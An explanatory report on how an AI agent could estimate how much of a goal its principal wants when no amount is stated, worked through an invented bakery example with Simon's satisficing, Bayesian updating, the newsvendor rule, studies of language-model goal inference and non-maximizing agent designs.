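# How an AI Agent Can Estimate How Much of a Goal Someone Wants

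## What it means to leave the wanted amount unstated

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that takes a goal in ordinary words and works towards it over many steps, such as searching, writing, buying, sending messages and checking the results. People often ask an agent to increase or reduce something without saying how much would be enough. For example, a landlord might want lower heating bills, or a club might want more members. The agent still has to settle on an amount, if only by deciding when to stop working and spending. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its *principal*. This report is about how an agent could estimate the amount its principal wants when the principal has not said.

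The example throughout is an invented bakery with one shop and 40 online orders a week. The owner tells an agent, "get us more online orders." She might be thinking of 50 a week, or 80, or 200.

If the owner means 50 orders a week, the agent needs to find ten more. It could probably do that by fixing whatever is clumsy about the order page and writing to customers who haven't bought anything for a while, and nothing in the kitchen would have to change. Eighty orders would double the present trade. Old customers alone are unlikely to supply that, so the agent would need paid adverts and perhaps a discount on first orders, and the owner would want somebody to pack boxes in the mornings. Two hundred means about 33 orders a day over a six-day week, where the shop now handles about seven. That would be close to a different business, with another oven or a night shift, a delivery firm, and probably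 a listing on a food platform that keeps a share of every sale.

The first steps are the same in all three cases, though. Fixing the order page is worth doing however much the owner wants, so the agent can start without knowing the amount. The amount starts to matter when the cheap measures run out and the next step costs significant money or commits the owner to something.

Someone can have a good reason for leaving the amount unstated, such as not yet knowing how much they will want. In his Nobel lecture, the American social scientist Herbert Simon (1978) used similar reasoning to partly explain why firms hire employees when they could buy specified services by contract. An employer often doesn't yet know what he will want. He hires a secretary before he knows which letters he will need, and the secretary has no great preference between one letter and another, so both can easily put off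 the choice. The bakery owner may likewise want to see what the first few weeks cost before she commits to a figure.

### Aspiration levels and satisficing

An *aspiration level* is the amount of an outcome at which the principal would count the goal as met. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs trace the term to German psychology of the early 1930s in *Satisficing* (2022). Economists know it mainly from *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), in which Simon attacked the textbook "economic man", who knows his options, can rank every possible outcome and picks the best. Simon saw no evidence that people make such computations when a choice is at all complex, and he proposed a simpler model.

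Simon's main example is a man selling a house. The seller puts a value *V*(*s*) on each outcome *s*, here a sale price. In the full theory *V* can take any number of values, but Simon let it take only two: 1 if the price is satisfactory, say at least $15,000, and 0 if it isn't. The seller then doesn't have to rank all possible prices. He looks at offers as they come and takes the first satisfactory one. Simon later called this *satisficing*, which means looking for an option that reaches an aspiration level instead of the best option. The word isn't in the 1955 paper; Simon introduced it a year later, as Artinger and colleagues note. Satisficing can save a lot of effort. When Simon tried a procedure of this kind on two chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations out of roughly 10<sup>24</sup> legal ones.

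Simon himself raised the obvious objection that $16,000 and $25,000 may both be very satisfactory, but any sensible seller would rather have $25,000. One of his replies was that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives, so he never compares the two. Another was that each further dollar may matter less than the one before, so a single step from unsatisfactory to satisfactory is a tolerable approximation to the seller's real preferences. The second reply is more useful for the bakery. Taken literally, an aspiration level of 80 makes 79 orders a failure and 5,000 orders no better than 80, which is not how bakers think. Artinger and colleagues also find it somewhat counter-intuitive that all results above the aspiration level should be worth the same. It is safer to read "80" as roughly the point where the owner's interest in further orders drops off.

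Simon's seller has his own aspiration level and does the searching himself, so he knows when to stop. In the bakery, the owner has the aspiration level, but the agent does the searching. If she had stated the number, the agent could satisfice on her behalf fairly easily. Without it, the agent has a rule to stop at her level but no value for that level.

The unstated amount can also change. Simon offered what he called a "vague principle" that people's aspiration level rises as they find it easy to discover satisfactory options and falls as they find it hard. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) apply this to the house sale in *Simon's bounded rationality*. A run of offers just below the seller's minimum encourages him to raise it, while a run of low bids leads him to lower it. As an example of downward adjustment, Artinger and colleagues report that virtually all the used-car dealers in one study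 of an online market started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold.

How fast and how far an aspiration level moves is much less clear. Giarlotta and Petralia say there is still no generally accepted theory of this. Some formal versions give odd results. In *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, Wall (2021) simulated managers who adjusted their aspirations in Simon's way. The managers' aspiration levels oscillated and at times fell below zero as their problems became more interdependent.

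The agent's own work is part of the experience that shifts the level, so an estimate that was right on the first day can become outdated. Suppose the owner began with 80 orders in mind and the agent reaches 80 in a fortnight for almost nothing. She may well now want 100. If instead 60 orders have already cost her a month's profit in adverts, she may decide that 60 is fine. This doesn't mean the agent should raise the target by itself whenever things go well, because the principle describes how the owner's wishes change, and the agent can only guess what they are.

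### Enough, too little and too much

A goal without a number leaves three amounts unknown: the aspiration level, the floor (the least the principal would accept) and the ceiling (the amount beyond which more is unwelcome). Suppose the owner has 80 orders in mind. Her floor might be 55, because fewer orders wouldn't be worth the effort, and her ceiling might be 120, because the oven can't keep up with more. The figures of 50, 80 and 200 in the original example are competing guesses at her aspiration level, and each would come with its own floor and ceiling.

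Writers on satisficing often treat the floor and the aspiration level as the same thing. Artinger and colleagues define an aspiration level as the minimum that a decision-maker finds acceptable, which is a floor. Simon wrote that a house seller's line could be drawn at the psychologist's aspiration level or at the economist's point of indifference, the price at which the seller doesn't care whether he sells or keeps the house, and he put both at $15,000. But the two can easily differ. A seller could be indifferent at $15,000 and feel that he had achieved his goal only at $18,000. Experimenters can ask about the floor and the aspiration level separately. In *Satisficing in financial decision making* (2009), participants divided money between riskless bonds and risky assets, and the researchers asked them for both a subsistence threshold and a success threshold.

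What follows is mainly about the aspiration level, but the ceiling also matters when an agent aims too high. *Overshoot* means aiming at more of the goal than the principal wants, and spending money, taking risks or causing side effects as a result. *Undershoot* means stopping at less of the goal than the principal wants. Suppose the owner's aspiration level is 80 orders and her ceiling is 120. Twenty extra orders that arrive for free are welcome and don't count as overshoot. If the agent buys adverts to win those twenty, it has overshot, because the owner is paying for something she would not have chosen to buy. Above 120, extra orders do harm even if they cost nothing to attract.

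A bakery went far past its ceiling in a case reported in 2011 that involved no AI. Rachel Brown, the owner of Need a Cake in Berkshire, England, offered a dozen cupcakes at 75 per cent off through the discount voucher website Groupon. Her shop usually got about 100 orders a month, and she expected a few hundred from the offer, according to Peralta (2011), in *Too Sweet A Deal?*. She got 8,500, about seven years of ordinary trade. Brown lost between £2.50 and £3 on each batch and paid another £12,500 for staff and deliveries, which wiped out the year's profit. She told the *Telegraph*, in remarks that appear in ABC News' *Groupon Deal Burns Small Bakery With Orders for 102,000 Cupcakes* (2011), that the agency staff she brought in were far less skilled than she was and that she worried about standards. The bakery said it almost went bust, according to the BBC's *Groupon vouchers decision cost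 Berkshire business thousands*. A Groupon spokeswoman said there was no limit on the number of vouchers it could sell.

Price was part of the problem, since the offer lost money from the first order. But at a £3 loss per order, 300 orders would have lost £900, which a small firm might reasonably spend on finding new customers. At 8,500 orders, the loss is £25,500. A cap on the number of orders would have made the promotion ordinary instead of ruinous. A shop with 100 orders a month might never mention its upper limit because it has never come near it.

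Simon's paper also suggests where ceilings come from. He allowed a person to care about several outcomes, with an aspiration level for each, and counted an option as satisfactory only if it met every level. The bakery owner mentioned only orders, but she presumably also has levels for profit, the quality of the bread and how early she gets up. On this view, her ceiling on orders is the point at which more orders would push one of those other outcomes below its level, so an agent can't predict the ceiling from the order count alone.

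### Degree and direction

An agent that reads "more online orders" knows what the owner wants but not how much of it. Many other requests leave the goal itself unclear. If the owner had written "sort out our website", she might have wanted it to be faster, prettier or cheaper to run, and the agent would have to learn which she meant before it could use an estimate of how much she wanted.

Simon saw a case of this in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two public bodies ran the city's playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on the programme's objectives but quarrelled continually over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. The head of public works saw a playground as a green space in a crowded grey city, while the head of recreation saw it as a place where children could play together with adult help. Agreeing on an amount of "better playgrounds" would not have ended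 the quarrel, because the two men wanted different things.

Doubt about degree is easier to work with than doubt about direction, since the possible answers lie along a line. An agent that aims at 70 orders when the owner wanted 80 has done most of the job, whereas one that makes the website prettier when she wanted it cheaper may have done none of it. The two kinds of doubt can overlap, because people often replace a broad aim with a narrower one that they can count, as Simon observed. Online orders are probably the owner's countable substitute for a decent income, and if she wanted 200, that would suggest she had another aim, such as opening a second shop. Most of what follows assumes that the agent has the direction right.

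It then needs *clues*, meaning facts about the principal or the situation that make some aspiration levels more likely than others. Four sources of them come up repeatedly:

- what the principal has asked for or settled for in the past;
- the size of the business, here one shop and 40 orders a week;
- the resources that come with the request, since £100 for adverts suggests a different number from £10,000;
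- the principal's answers to clarifying questions.

None of these alone is likely to establish how much the owner wants, and combining them is a problem in probability. The owner may also have no *settled threshold*, meaning an aspiration level she held before anybody asked her; Simon remarked that one doesn't know how well one likes cheese until one has eaten some.

All this assumes that most people who ask for more of something would, at some amount, have enough. Whether human goals are bounded in this way is a larger question, and the assumption is certainly false of some principals. A charity collecting for earthquake relief may want every pound it can get, and an owner may want to grow her firm as fast as the bank allows. Such principals do mean "as much as possible", and an agent that stopped at some sensible-looking figure would achieve less than they wanted.

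## How clues become an estimate, and an estimate becomes a choice

Suppose the bakery owner does have an amount in mind, and it is 50, 80 or 200 orders a week. The agent has to estimate how probable each amount is, given what it knows about her, and then choose one to aim for. These are separate problems, because two agents working for different owners could agree on the probabilities and still be right to choose different targets. Falling short might harm one owner a lot and the other very little.

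### From clues to probabilities

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities when new information comes in. It starts from a *prior*, meaning the probabilities the agent gives to the possible levels before it uses the clues about this principal. Each clue then needs a *likelihood* for every level, which is the probability that the clue would turn up if the principal wanted that level. The agent multiplies prior by likelihood, level by level, and divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1. The results are the *posterior*, the probabilities after the clue. For a level *L* and a clue *c*:

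P(*L* | *c*) = P(*c* | *L*) × P(*L*) ÷ (the sum of P(*c* | *L*) × P(*L*) over all levels)

All the bakery's numbers in this section are invented. The agent starts with a prior of 0.50 for 50 orders, 0.35 for 80 and 0.15 for 200. A real agent might base its prior on surveys of what small-business owners want. The owner then sets aside 300 euros for the job. The agent estimates that about that much would be offered by 50 per cent of owners who want 50 orders, 40 per cent of those who want 80 and 10 per cent of those who want 200. Later she remarks that last year's rise of 25 per cent, from 32 orders to 40, was plenty. The agent puts the likelihood of that remark at 0.6 if she wants 50 orders, 0.3 if she wants 80 and 0.1 if she wants 200.

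| | 50 orders | 80 orders | 200 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood of the 300-euro budget | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Posterior after the budget | 0.617 | 0.346 | 0.037 |
| Likelihood of the remark | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Posterior after both clues | 0.775 | 0.217 | 0.008 |

For the budget, the three products are 0.25, 0.14 and 0.015. They add up to 0.405, and 0.25 divided by 0.405 is 0.617. The posterior after the budget becomes the prior for the remark. Taking the clues in the other order would give the same final row.

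Neither clue is strong. Plenty of owners who want 80 orders would also offer 300 euros, and an owner who wants 200 might offer it as a first instalment. But weak clues can quickly become strong evidence when they favour the same answer. At the start, 50 orders was about 3.3 times as probable as 200. The budget multiplies that ratio by 5 and the remark multiplies it by 6, so 50 ends up about 100 times as probable as 200.

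The answer depends on which levels are on the list. If the owner wants 100 orders and 100 isn't on the list, the agent can't learn this from any clue, because a probability that starts at zero stays at zero. It will conclude that she wants 80 or 200 instead. A real agent would use a finer list, perhaps every multiple of ten, which makes the table wider but doesn't change the method.

The answer also depends on the likelihoods, but some matter much more than others. Raising the remark's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 for owners who want 200 would only lower the posterior for 50 from 0.775 to 0.763. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 for owners who want 80 would lower the posterior for 50 to 0.677. So it's worth taking more care over how well the clues distinguish 50 from 80 than over how probable they are for owners who want 200.

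### From probabilities to a target

If the agent aims for the most probable level (50) or the probability-weighted average of the three levels (about 58), it ignores how bad each error would be.

Let *u* be the cost to the owner of each order by which the target falls short of her level, and *o* the cost of each order by which it exceeds her level. The *u* might be the profit she loses on an order she wanted. The *o* might be advertising money spent on an order she wouldn't have paid for. Now take any target *t* and ask whether the agent should raise it by one order. If her level is above *t*, the extra order saves *u*. If her level is *t* or lower, the extra order costs *o*. Write F(*t*) for the probability that her level is *t* or lower. Raising the target is then worthwhile when

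*u* × (1 − F(*t*)) > *o* × F(*t*), which is the same as F(*t*) < *u*/(*u* + *o*).

The agent should therefore set the target at the lowest level *t* whose cumulative probability, F(*t*), is at least *u*/(*u* + *o*). This is the *newsvendor rule*, named after a newspaper seller who has to decide in the morning how many copies to buy, and who loses money both on unsold copies and on customers he has to turn away. The fraction *u*/(*u* + *o*) is the *critical fractile*.

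With both clues, the cumulative probabilities are 0.775 at 50 orders, 0.992 at 80 and 1 at 200. Suppose a missing order costs the owner 4 euros and an unwanted one costs her 1 euro. The critical fractile is then 0.8. The cumulative probability at 50 orders is just below that, so the target is 80, although 50 is more than three times as probable. If a missing order costs only 1 euro and an unwanted one costs 3, perhaps because she would need agency staff to pack it, the fractile is 0.25 and the target is 50.

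Adding up the expected costs gives the same answer. With *u* = 4 and *o* = 1, aiming at 50 has an expected cost of 30.7 euros, aiming at 80 costs 27.0 and aiming at 200 costs 142. A clarifying question is worth at most 27.0 euros here, because a perfect answer would remove only that cost.

The clues also change how lopsided the costs must be before the agent should aim high:

| What the agent has used | Aim at 80 or more if *u* exceeds | Aim at 200 if *u* exceeds |
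|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 1 × *o* | 5.7 × *o* |
| Prior and budget | 1.6 × *o* | 26 × *o* |
| Prior, budget and remark | 3.4 × *o* | 128 × *o* |

Before seeing any clues, an agent would be right to go for 200 if it believed a missed order was six times as bad as an unwanted one. After two mild clues, it would be right to do so only if it believed a missed order was more than 128 times as bad.

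The rule assumes a fixed cost for each missing order and a fixed cost for each unwanted one. That assumption fails at the owner's ceiling, because once the oven is full, each further order could cost her far more than the one before. An agent that knows about the oven should instead add up the expected cost of each target, as above, using the steeper costs. It needs evidence about what makes each kind of error costly. The agent also doesn't have to commit to a target on the first day, since it passes 50 on the way to 80 and can reconsider there.

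### Counting one clue twice

Multiplying the two likelihoods is valid only if the clues are *conditionally independent*, meaning that among owners who want the same level, those who offer 300 euros are just as likely as the others to make the remark about last year. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) sets the same condition for its formula for combining different kinds of evidence about what a person wants.

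The bakery's clues probably fail this test, because someone who is generally careful with money will tend both to offer a small budget and to be content with modest growth. In the extreme case, every owner who offers 300 euros would also make the remark, whatever level she wants. The remark then adds no information, and the agent should keep the posterior it had after the budget alone, with 0.617 on 50 orders. An agent that multiplies the two likelihoods anyway gets 0.775, because it counts the owner's thrift twice.

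That can change the target. Suppose a missing order costs 2 euros and an unwanted one costs 1, so the critical fractile is 0.667. Under the two-clue posterior, the probability that the owner wants 50 orders or fewer is above 0.667, so the agent aims for 50. Under the one-clue posterior it isn't, so the agent should have aimed for 80. If the one-clue posterior is right, aiming for 50 instead of 80 raises the owner's expected cost from 27.4 euros to 31.9.

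An extra 4.5 euros matters little, but the error grows with the number of clues. An agent with access to a year of the owner's emails might find ten remarks about money being tight. If an owner who wants 50 is twice as likely to make each remark as one who wants 80, multiplying the ten ratios would shift the odds toward 50 by a factor of about a thousand, even though all ten remarks may come from a single bad year.

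The exact remedy is to ask a different question about the later clue. In symbols:

P(budget and remark | *L*) = P(budget | *L*) × P(remark | *L*, budget)

The agent should estimate how likely an owner who wants 80 orders *and has already offered only 300 euros* would be to make the remark. If that likelihood is about the same for every level the owner might want, the agent should not change its probabilities. If the agent can't judge this, it can use only the stronger of two similar clues, which is crude but fairly safe.

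### Reading behaviour as a choice

So far the likelihoods have been invented. A real agent needs some basis for saying how probable it is that an owner who wants 80 orders would offer 300 euros. Jeon and colleagues propose a general recipe, which they wrote with robots in mind. It treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, often options that nobody listed, and it assumes the person tends to choose what serves their aims. The probability of a choice is then

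P(choice | aims) = exp(*β* × value of that choice) ÷ (the sum of exp(*β* × value) over all the options)

where *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose there are two options and one is better by a single unit of value. At *β* = 0 the person chooses at random and the choice carries no information. At *β* = 1 they pick the better option 73 per cent of the time, and at *β* = 3 they do so 95 per cent of the time. Jeon and colleagues derive this formula from a person who on average comes within some margin of the best option. They call that satisficing, though Simon's house seller only compares an offer with his own minimum and needs no idea of what the best offer would be.

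Assigning a value to a robot's behaviour is easier than assigning one to a sentence or a push. The recipe therefore includes a "grounding function", which translates each of a person's options into the robot behaviour that would follow from it. For example, someone who can switch a robot off or leave it alone is choosing between "stop here" and "carry on as planned". If they switch it off, the robot can infer that they preferred stopping to carrying on, and apply that lesson later.

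The same reasoning applies to evidence that people give unintentionally. In an example Jeon and colleagues take from earlier work, a robot can reach its goal by crossing a carpet or following a paved path. The carpet is pristine, so people must have been avoiding it, and the robot should avoid it too.

An agent can also learn more from instructions by treating them as choices among things the person could have said. A robot that never moves would literally obey "Do not go into the water," but anyone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Similarly, 41 orders would literally satisfy the bakery owner's request for "more online orders," but hardly anyone would brief an agent to win one extra order. An owner who wanted five times her present trade would probably have mentioned it. So the wording is mild evidence against both extremes, even before the agent looks at any budget. Jeon and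 colleagues would also treat a person's choice of *how* to give feedback as evidence. By that logic, because the owner could have named a number and didn't, it is a little more likely that she has no exact number in mind.

The recipe fails if the agent gets the set of options wrong, which Jeon and colleagues acknowledge as a risk when the options are implicit. The earlier calculation assumed that the owner could have offered much more than 300 euros and chose not to. But if 300 euros is all the shop can spare, offering it is a sign of ambition, and the likelihoods might be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With the same prior, the posterior becomes 0.30 for 50 orders, 0.42 for 80 and 0.27 for 200. The same offer now almost doubles the probability of 200 orders, which it nearly ruled out in the earlier calculation.

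A wrong assumption about how people choose can mislead as badly as a wrong set of options. The formula treats mistakes as random, so they should roughly even out over many choices, but real people also make the same mistake repeatedly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes he didn't. A program could predict perfectly when he will smoke and still be wrong about what he values.

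Evans and colleagues built a model that allows for such patterns and tested it on a simulated person who walks through a small grid of streets to find a meal. Over three outings, the person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that allows only for random slips implies that the person prefers doughnuts. Their model also allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overrate whatever is close at hand, as when someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow but would wait the extra day if both were a month away. It gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café but gives in to temptation when the route passes the doughnut shop. That is barely better than even, but three meals are too little evidence for a much stronger conclusion.

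People seem to reason this way too. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people similar walks by someone who had previously favoured the café. The explanations that participants rated highest involved giving in to temptation or taking a detour to avoid it.

Their model also allows for false beliefs. A walker may take an odd route because he is heading for a noodle shop that he doesn't know is closed. Similarly, a bakery owner who has never bought advertising may think that 300 euros buys a lot of it. She could want 200 orders and offer 300 euros in good faith, and an agent that assumed she knew the prices would underestimate how many orders she wants.

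If the agent allows for biases and false beliefs, several explanations fit the same behaviour, and it needs more evidence to tell them apart. That still seems better for the bakery, because a spread-out posterior gives the agent a reason to ask, whereas a confident posterior based on a wrong model of the owner doesn't. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person can infer something worse than what its designer could have written by hand.

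### Language models as the estimator

An agent built on a language model could do this reasoning in words, or it could write down the probabilities and calculate. The arithmetic is no longer much of an obstacle. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented families of proteins, told several language models the exact prior and likelihoods, and compared the models' posteriors with the correct ones. When the models had to answer at once, they put over 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer after a run of experiments than an ideal reasoner did. When recent models could reason at length first, their answers on the simple version of the task were almost exact.

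On a harder version, where no formula gives the likelihoods, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it had no tools. With Python, it wrote a proper simulation and matched the ideal reasoner. The bakery table is far easier than either version because it takes six multiplications.

Another result from the same paper matters more for an agent that works over weeks. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related events, such as whether a film's rating would pass various marks. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers broke the basic rules of probability in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. Filbry and colleagues recommend that an agent keep an explicit record of its current probabilities. For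 the bakery, this would be a short note that the agent reads at the start of each session and updates when the owner says something new.

In the protein task, though, the experimenters supplied the prior and the likelihoods, and nobody will supply them for the bakery. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, get likelihoods from the language model itself. They prompt it to role-play as a person with a particular goal and read off the probability it assigns to the user's words. "I'd like something sweet" should be more probable from a person who wants cocoa than from one who wants noodles. The same method would work with amounts. The agent could prompt the model to role-play as a baker who wants 80 orders and read off the probability that she calls last year's rise plenty.

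The language model scores each new remark in the context of the whole conversation, so the score already depends on what the user said before. This helps prevent the double counting described earlier. The method also includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model role-plays a person with no stated goal. If that explains a remark better than any goal on the list, the system proposes new goals to add. An agent with only 50, 80 and 200 on its list could then notice that the owner fits none of them.

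The method has a gap because the published procedure ranks goals by likelihood alone. This amounts to giving every goal the same prior, so two hundred orders would start with a probability of one third.

The test results are mixed. In a multiple-choice test of the inference step alone, the smaller of two Llama 3 models picked the right goal 94.4 per cent of the time, or 93.2 per cent when the list included the Unspecified Goal. In a grocery-shopping task and a household-robot task, human raters preferred the full system's results to those of a version that asked a language model to name the most likely goal instead of calculating it. But they saw no significant advantage over a version that kept no list of goals and acted on the conversation alone. Language models also played the users in these tasks, and a language model can probably predict another model's replies more easily than a person's.

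*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) divides the work similarly. A language model suggests what someone might prefer and, in a separate call for each suggestion, estimates how likely the person's actions would be if they had that preference. Bayes' rule combines the results.

A good estimate doesn't guarantee a good choice. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines estimate and choice separately in Gemma 2 9B, a small model given the task of recommending flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which one the user preferred. An ideal Bayesian assistant would update its beliefs about the user's tastes after every round and recommend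 the flight with the highest expected value.

Without special training, the model agreed with that ideal assistant only slightly more often than chance (one time in three). Training it on users' true choices raised agreement to 69 per cent, and training it instead on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, raised it to 84 per cent.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then decoded beliefs about the user's tastes from the models' internal activity and fed them into an explicit calculation of the best flight. The version trained on true choices held more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. This is a reason for an agent to write down its probabilities and the downsides of each option separately, then compute the target from them instead of naming a number directly. The evidence is indirect, however, because every user in the flight task wants as much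 as possible of some weighted mix of features, and none reaches a point where they have enough. The model is also small by current standards.

No test covered in this section asks a model to infer an amount. The closest tests ask it to infer other kinds of unstated goals, and the results vary a lot with the task. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) withheld some of a person's goals from language models and asked them to name the full set. A Qwen model found 75 per cent of the withheld goals in a task about planetary rovers, while a Gemma model found 30 per cent in one about satellites. Some wrong answers had too few goals and others had too many, so a model can find most of a person's goals and still add some the person doesn't have.

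*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 everyday requests with unstated requirements, such as a privacy limit that the agent could discover by looking around. The best model met the requirements in 48.3 per cent of the scenarios. Both tests are more about what people want than how much of it they want, but they suggest that these models find it harder to notice the clues and list the right possibilities than to do the multiplication that follows.

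### Acting on a level

Once the agent has a target, it needs a way to aim at it. An agent told to win "at least 80 orders" can comply by winning as many as possible, since 5,000 is at least 80. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and colleagues have been designing agents without this loophole in a project called SatisfIA. Their agents aim for an expected total *equal* to a given value, or inside a given range, so 5,000 would be a failure.

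*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that handles several quantities at once. The user supplies an *aspiration set*, which is the set of combinations of expected totals the user would accept. One of the paper's examples is buying ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mixture, for at most one euro each. The bakery owner's set might be 75 to 90 orders a week, at most 300 euros of advertising and at most six extra hours of packing. More is not better for any of these quantities, so the instruction includes the owner's limits on cost and effort as well as the number of orders.

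Before it acts, the agent calculates which expected totals it can achieve from every situation it might encounter. It then picks an action, choosing at random between several if no single one has the right expected result. After seeing the result, it sets a new aim for the remaining steps. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals will fall inside the aspiration set if the set was achievable at the start and the agent's model of the world is correct.

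An invented example with one quantity shows how the aim moves. An agent wants to add 40 orders a week and starts by redoing the order page, which is equally likely to add 5 or 15. After the smaller gain, its other measures could add from 0 to 60 more. After the larger gain, they could add from 0 to 80, since a better page also turns more advert clicks into orders. Before the agent knows which gain it will get, the expected total rise is therefore between 10 and 80, and the aim of 40 is three sevenths of the way along that range. The agent then aims three sevenths of the way along whichever range it ends up with, which is about 26 further orders after the small gain and 34 after the large one. The total rise is about 31 or 49, which averages 40.

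In this example, the general scheme would also let the agent aim for 35 further orders in the first case and 25 in the second, so that an owner who wanted 40 would get 40 both times. The proportional method is useful because simple subtraction can set a target the agent can't reach, for example after an unexpectedly large gain that it can't undo. But the proportional method guarantees only the average result, not the result on each occasion. The errors would even out for a household robot that shops every week, but the bakery owner has one bakery and asks once, so by the newsvendor calculation any error would cost her *u* for each missing order or *o* for each unwanted one.

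The advantage of this design is that it gives the agent more plans to choose from. Many plans have an expected rise of 40 orders, whereas usually only one or a few have the highest expected rise. Dima and colleagues use this choice to add safety criteria that steer the agent towards more conservative behaviour. For example, the bakery's agent could prefer sending letters to old customers over signing a year's contract with a delivery platform, as long as both lead to the same expected number of orders.

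The user has to supply the aspiration set, and the design has no procedure for inferring it from clues. An agent that had only the owner's original request would have to build the set from its posterior and its estimate of the costs. It could supply the single target of 80 orders, but that would leave out that 50 was more probable. A range of 50 to 80 would preserve more of the agent's information and give it more room to choose a cautious plan.

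## Past requests and past behaviour: evidence from field and choice data

An agent that has worked for the bakery before may have a record of what the owner asked for, what she got and when she stopped asking. That record could replace some of the invented likelihoods in the bakery calculation. For decades, economists and management researchers have tried to infer people's targets from similar records, such as mouse clicks, taxi trip sheets and company accounts, none of which contained a stated target.

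### Where a search stops

In the cleanest attempt, a laboratory experiment reported in *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) gave New York University undergraduates lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money and let them keep one. Each amount was written in words as a calculation with three or seven additions and subtractions, so working out an option's value took some effort.

Because the final choice alone would have revealed little about the search, the main experiment let students change their selection whenever they liked. Their payment depended on what they had selected at a random moment within two minutes, so they had a reason to select each better option as soon as they found it. The clicks of 76 students over 1,066 rounds then showed how each search progressed.

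Suppose a student selects an option worth $6, later switches to one worth $11, and submits it. Her stopping level is probably somewhere between the two. To turn many such sequences into an estimate, Caplin and colleagues assumed that everyone facing the same kind of list had the same stopping level *m*, which varied a little at random from one decision to the next. The probability of stopping at an option worth *v* dollars is then

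P(stop at *v*) = Φ(*v* − *m*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They chose the *m* that made the observed stops and continuations most probable. For lists of ten simple options it was $9.54. At that level, a student who finds $9 stops about 29 per cent of the time, and one who finds $11 stops about 93 per cent of the time.

The level rose to $15.54 for forty simple options. With the harder arithmetic, it was $6.36 for ten options and $10.84 for forty. The rule "carry on below the level, stop above it" matched 78 to 90 per cent of decisions, depending on the list, compared with half for guessing. The main rival explanation, that students searched for a fixed time and took the best option they had found, did badly because those who found a good option at once tended to stop then.

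This is a good result for an experiment on unstated levels, but the estimates describe groups, which matters for the bakery. Some students followed the rule closely and a few hardly at all, so a level estimated this way is more useful as a prior for a new principal than as a measurement of any one person.

The other limit is that every student would have preferred more than $9.54, but looking further no longer seemed worth the trouble. Caplin and colleagues give a formula for the optimal stopping point, where the expected improvement from examining one more option equals the cost of examining it. With the experiment's prize distribution, someone who cares only about expected money and puts that cost at 50 cents should stop at about $8.30. If the cost falls to 25 cents, she should hold out for about $11.10.

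The students didn't follow this formula exactly, since the length of the list mattered and the formula implies that it shouldn't. But their levels were lower when the arithmetic was harder, which fits the formula. If the owner stopped a past campaign because adverts became expensive, and the agent has since found a cheaper way to win orders, the old stopping point is probably too low.

### The usual day as a target

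Taxi drivers resemble the bakery owner more than students do, because they earn a living from their work and many can choose when to stop. In 1997 Colin Camerer and colleagues found that New York drivers worked shorter days when hourly earnings were higher, as if each stopped on reaching a daily income target. The drivers' trip sheets don't record such a target. The economist Henry Farber later treated it as unobserved and allowed it to vary from day to day. He concluded that it varied too much to be of much use for prediction.

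Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, took a simpler approach to Farber's data, which covered 21 drivers and 584 shifts. They assumed that a driver's target is what he expects to earn, and that an experienced driver expects roughly what he usually earns. So they used his average income on earlier shifts on the same day of the week as a stand-in for his target. They estimated a target for hours in the same way, because a driver might also have a usual length of day in mind.

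They left the current shift out of the average because a driver who stopped early would otherwise lower his own estimated target and seem to have reached it. This left each driver's first Monday, first Tuesday and so on without a usable target, so they lost 3,124 of their 13,461 observations.

With controls for weather, location and time of day, passing the hours target made a driver 15.5 percentage points more likely to stop after a given trip, and passing the income target made stopping 5.6 points more likely. When Crawford and Meng used one average for the whole week to set each target, these effects shrank to 3.0 and 2.0 points. Drivers earned more from Thursday to Sunday, so a single average was too low for those days and too high for the rest.

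Which target mattered depended on how the shift began. After an unusually good first hour, a driver's hours predicted when he stopped and his income didn't. After a poor first hour, the reverse was true. Crawford and Meng infer that drivers usually carry on past the first target they reach and stop at the second. A driver with targets of $160 and eight hours might therefore go home with $220 on a good day, and anyone who took $220 as his income target would overestimate it by $60.

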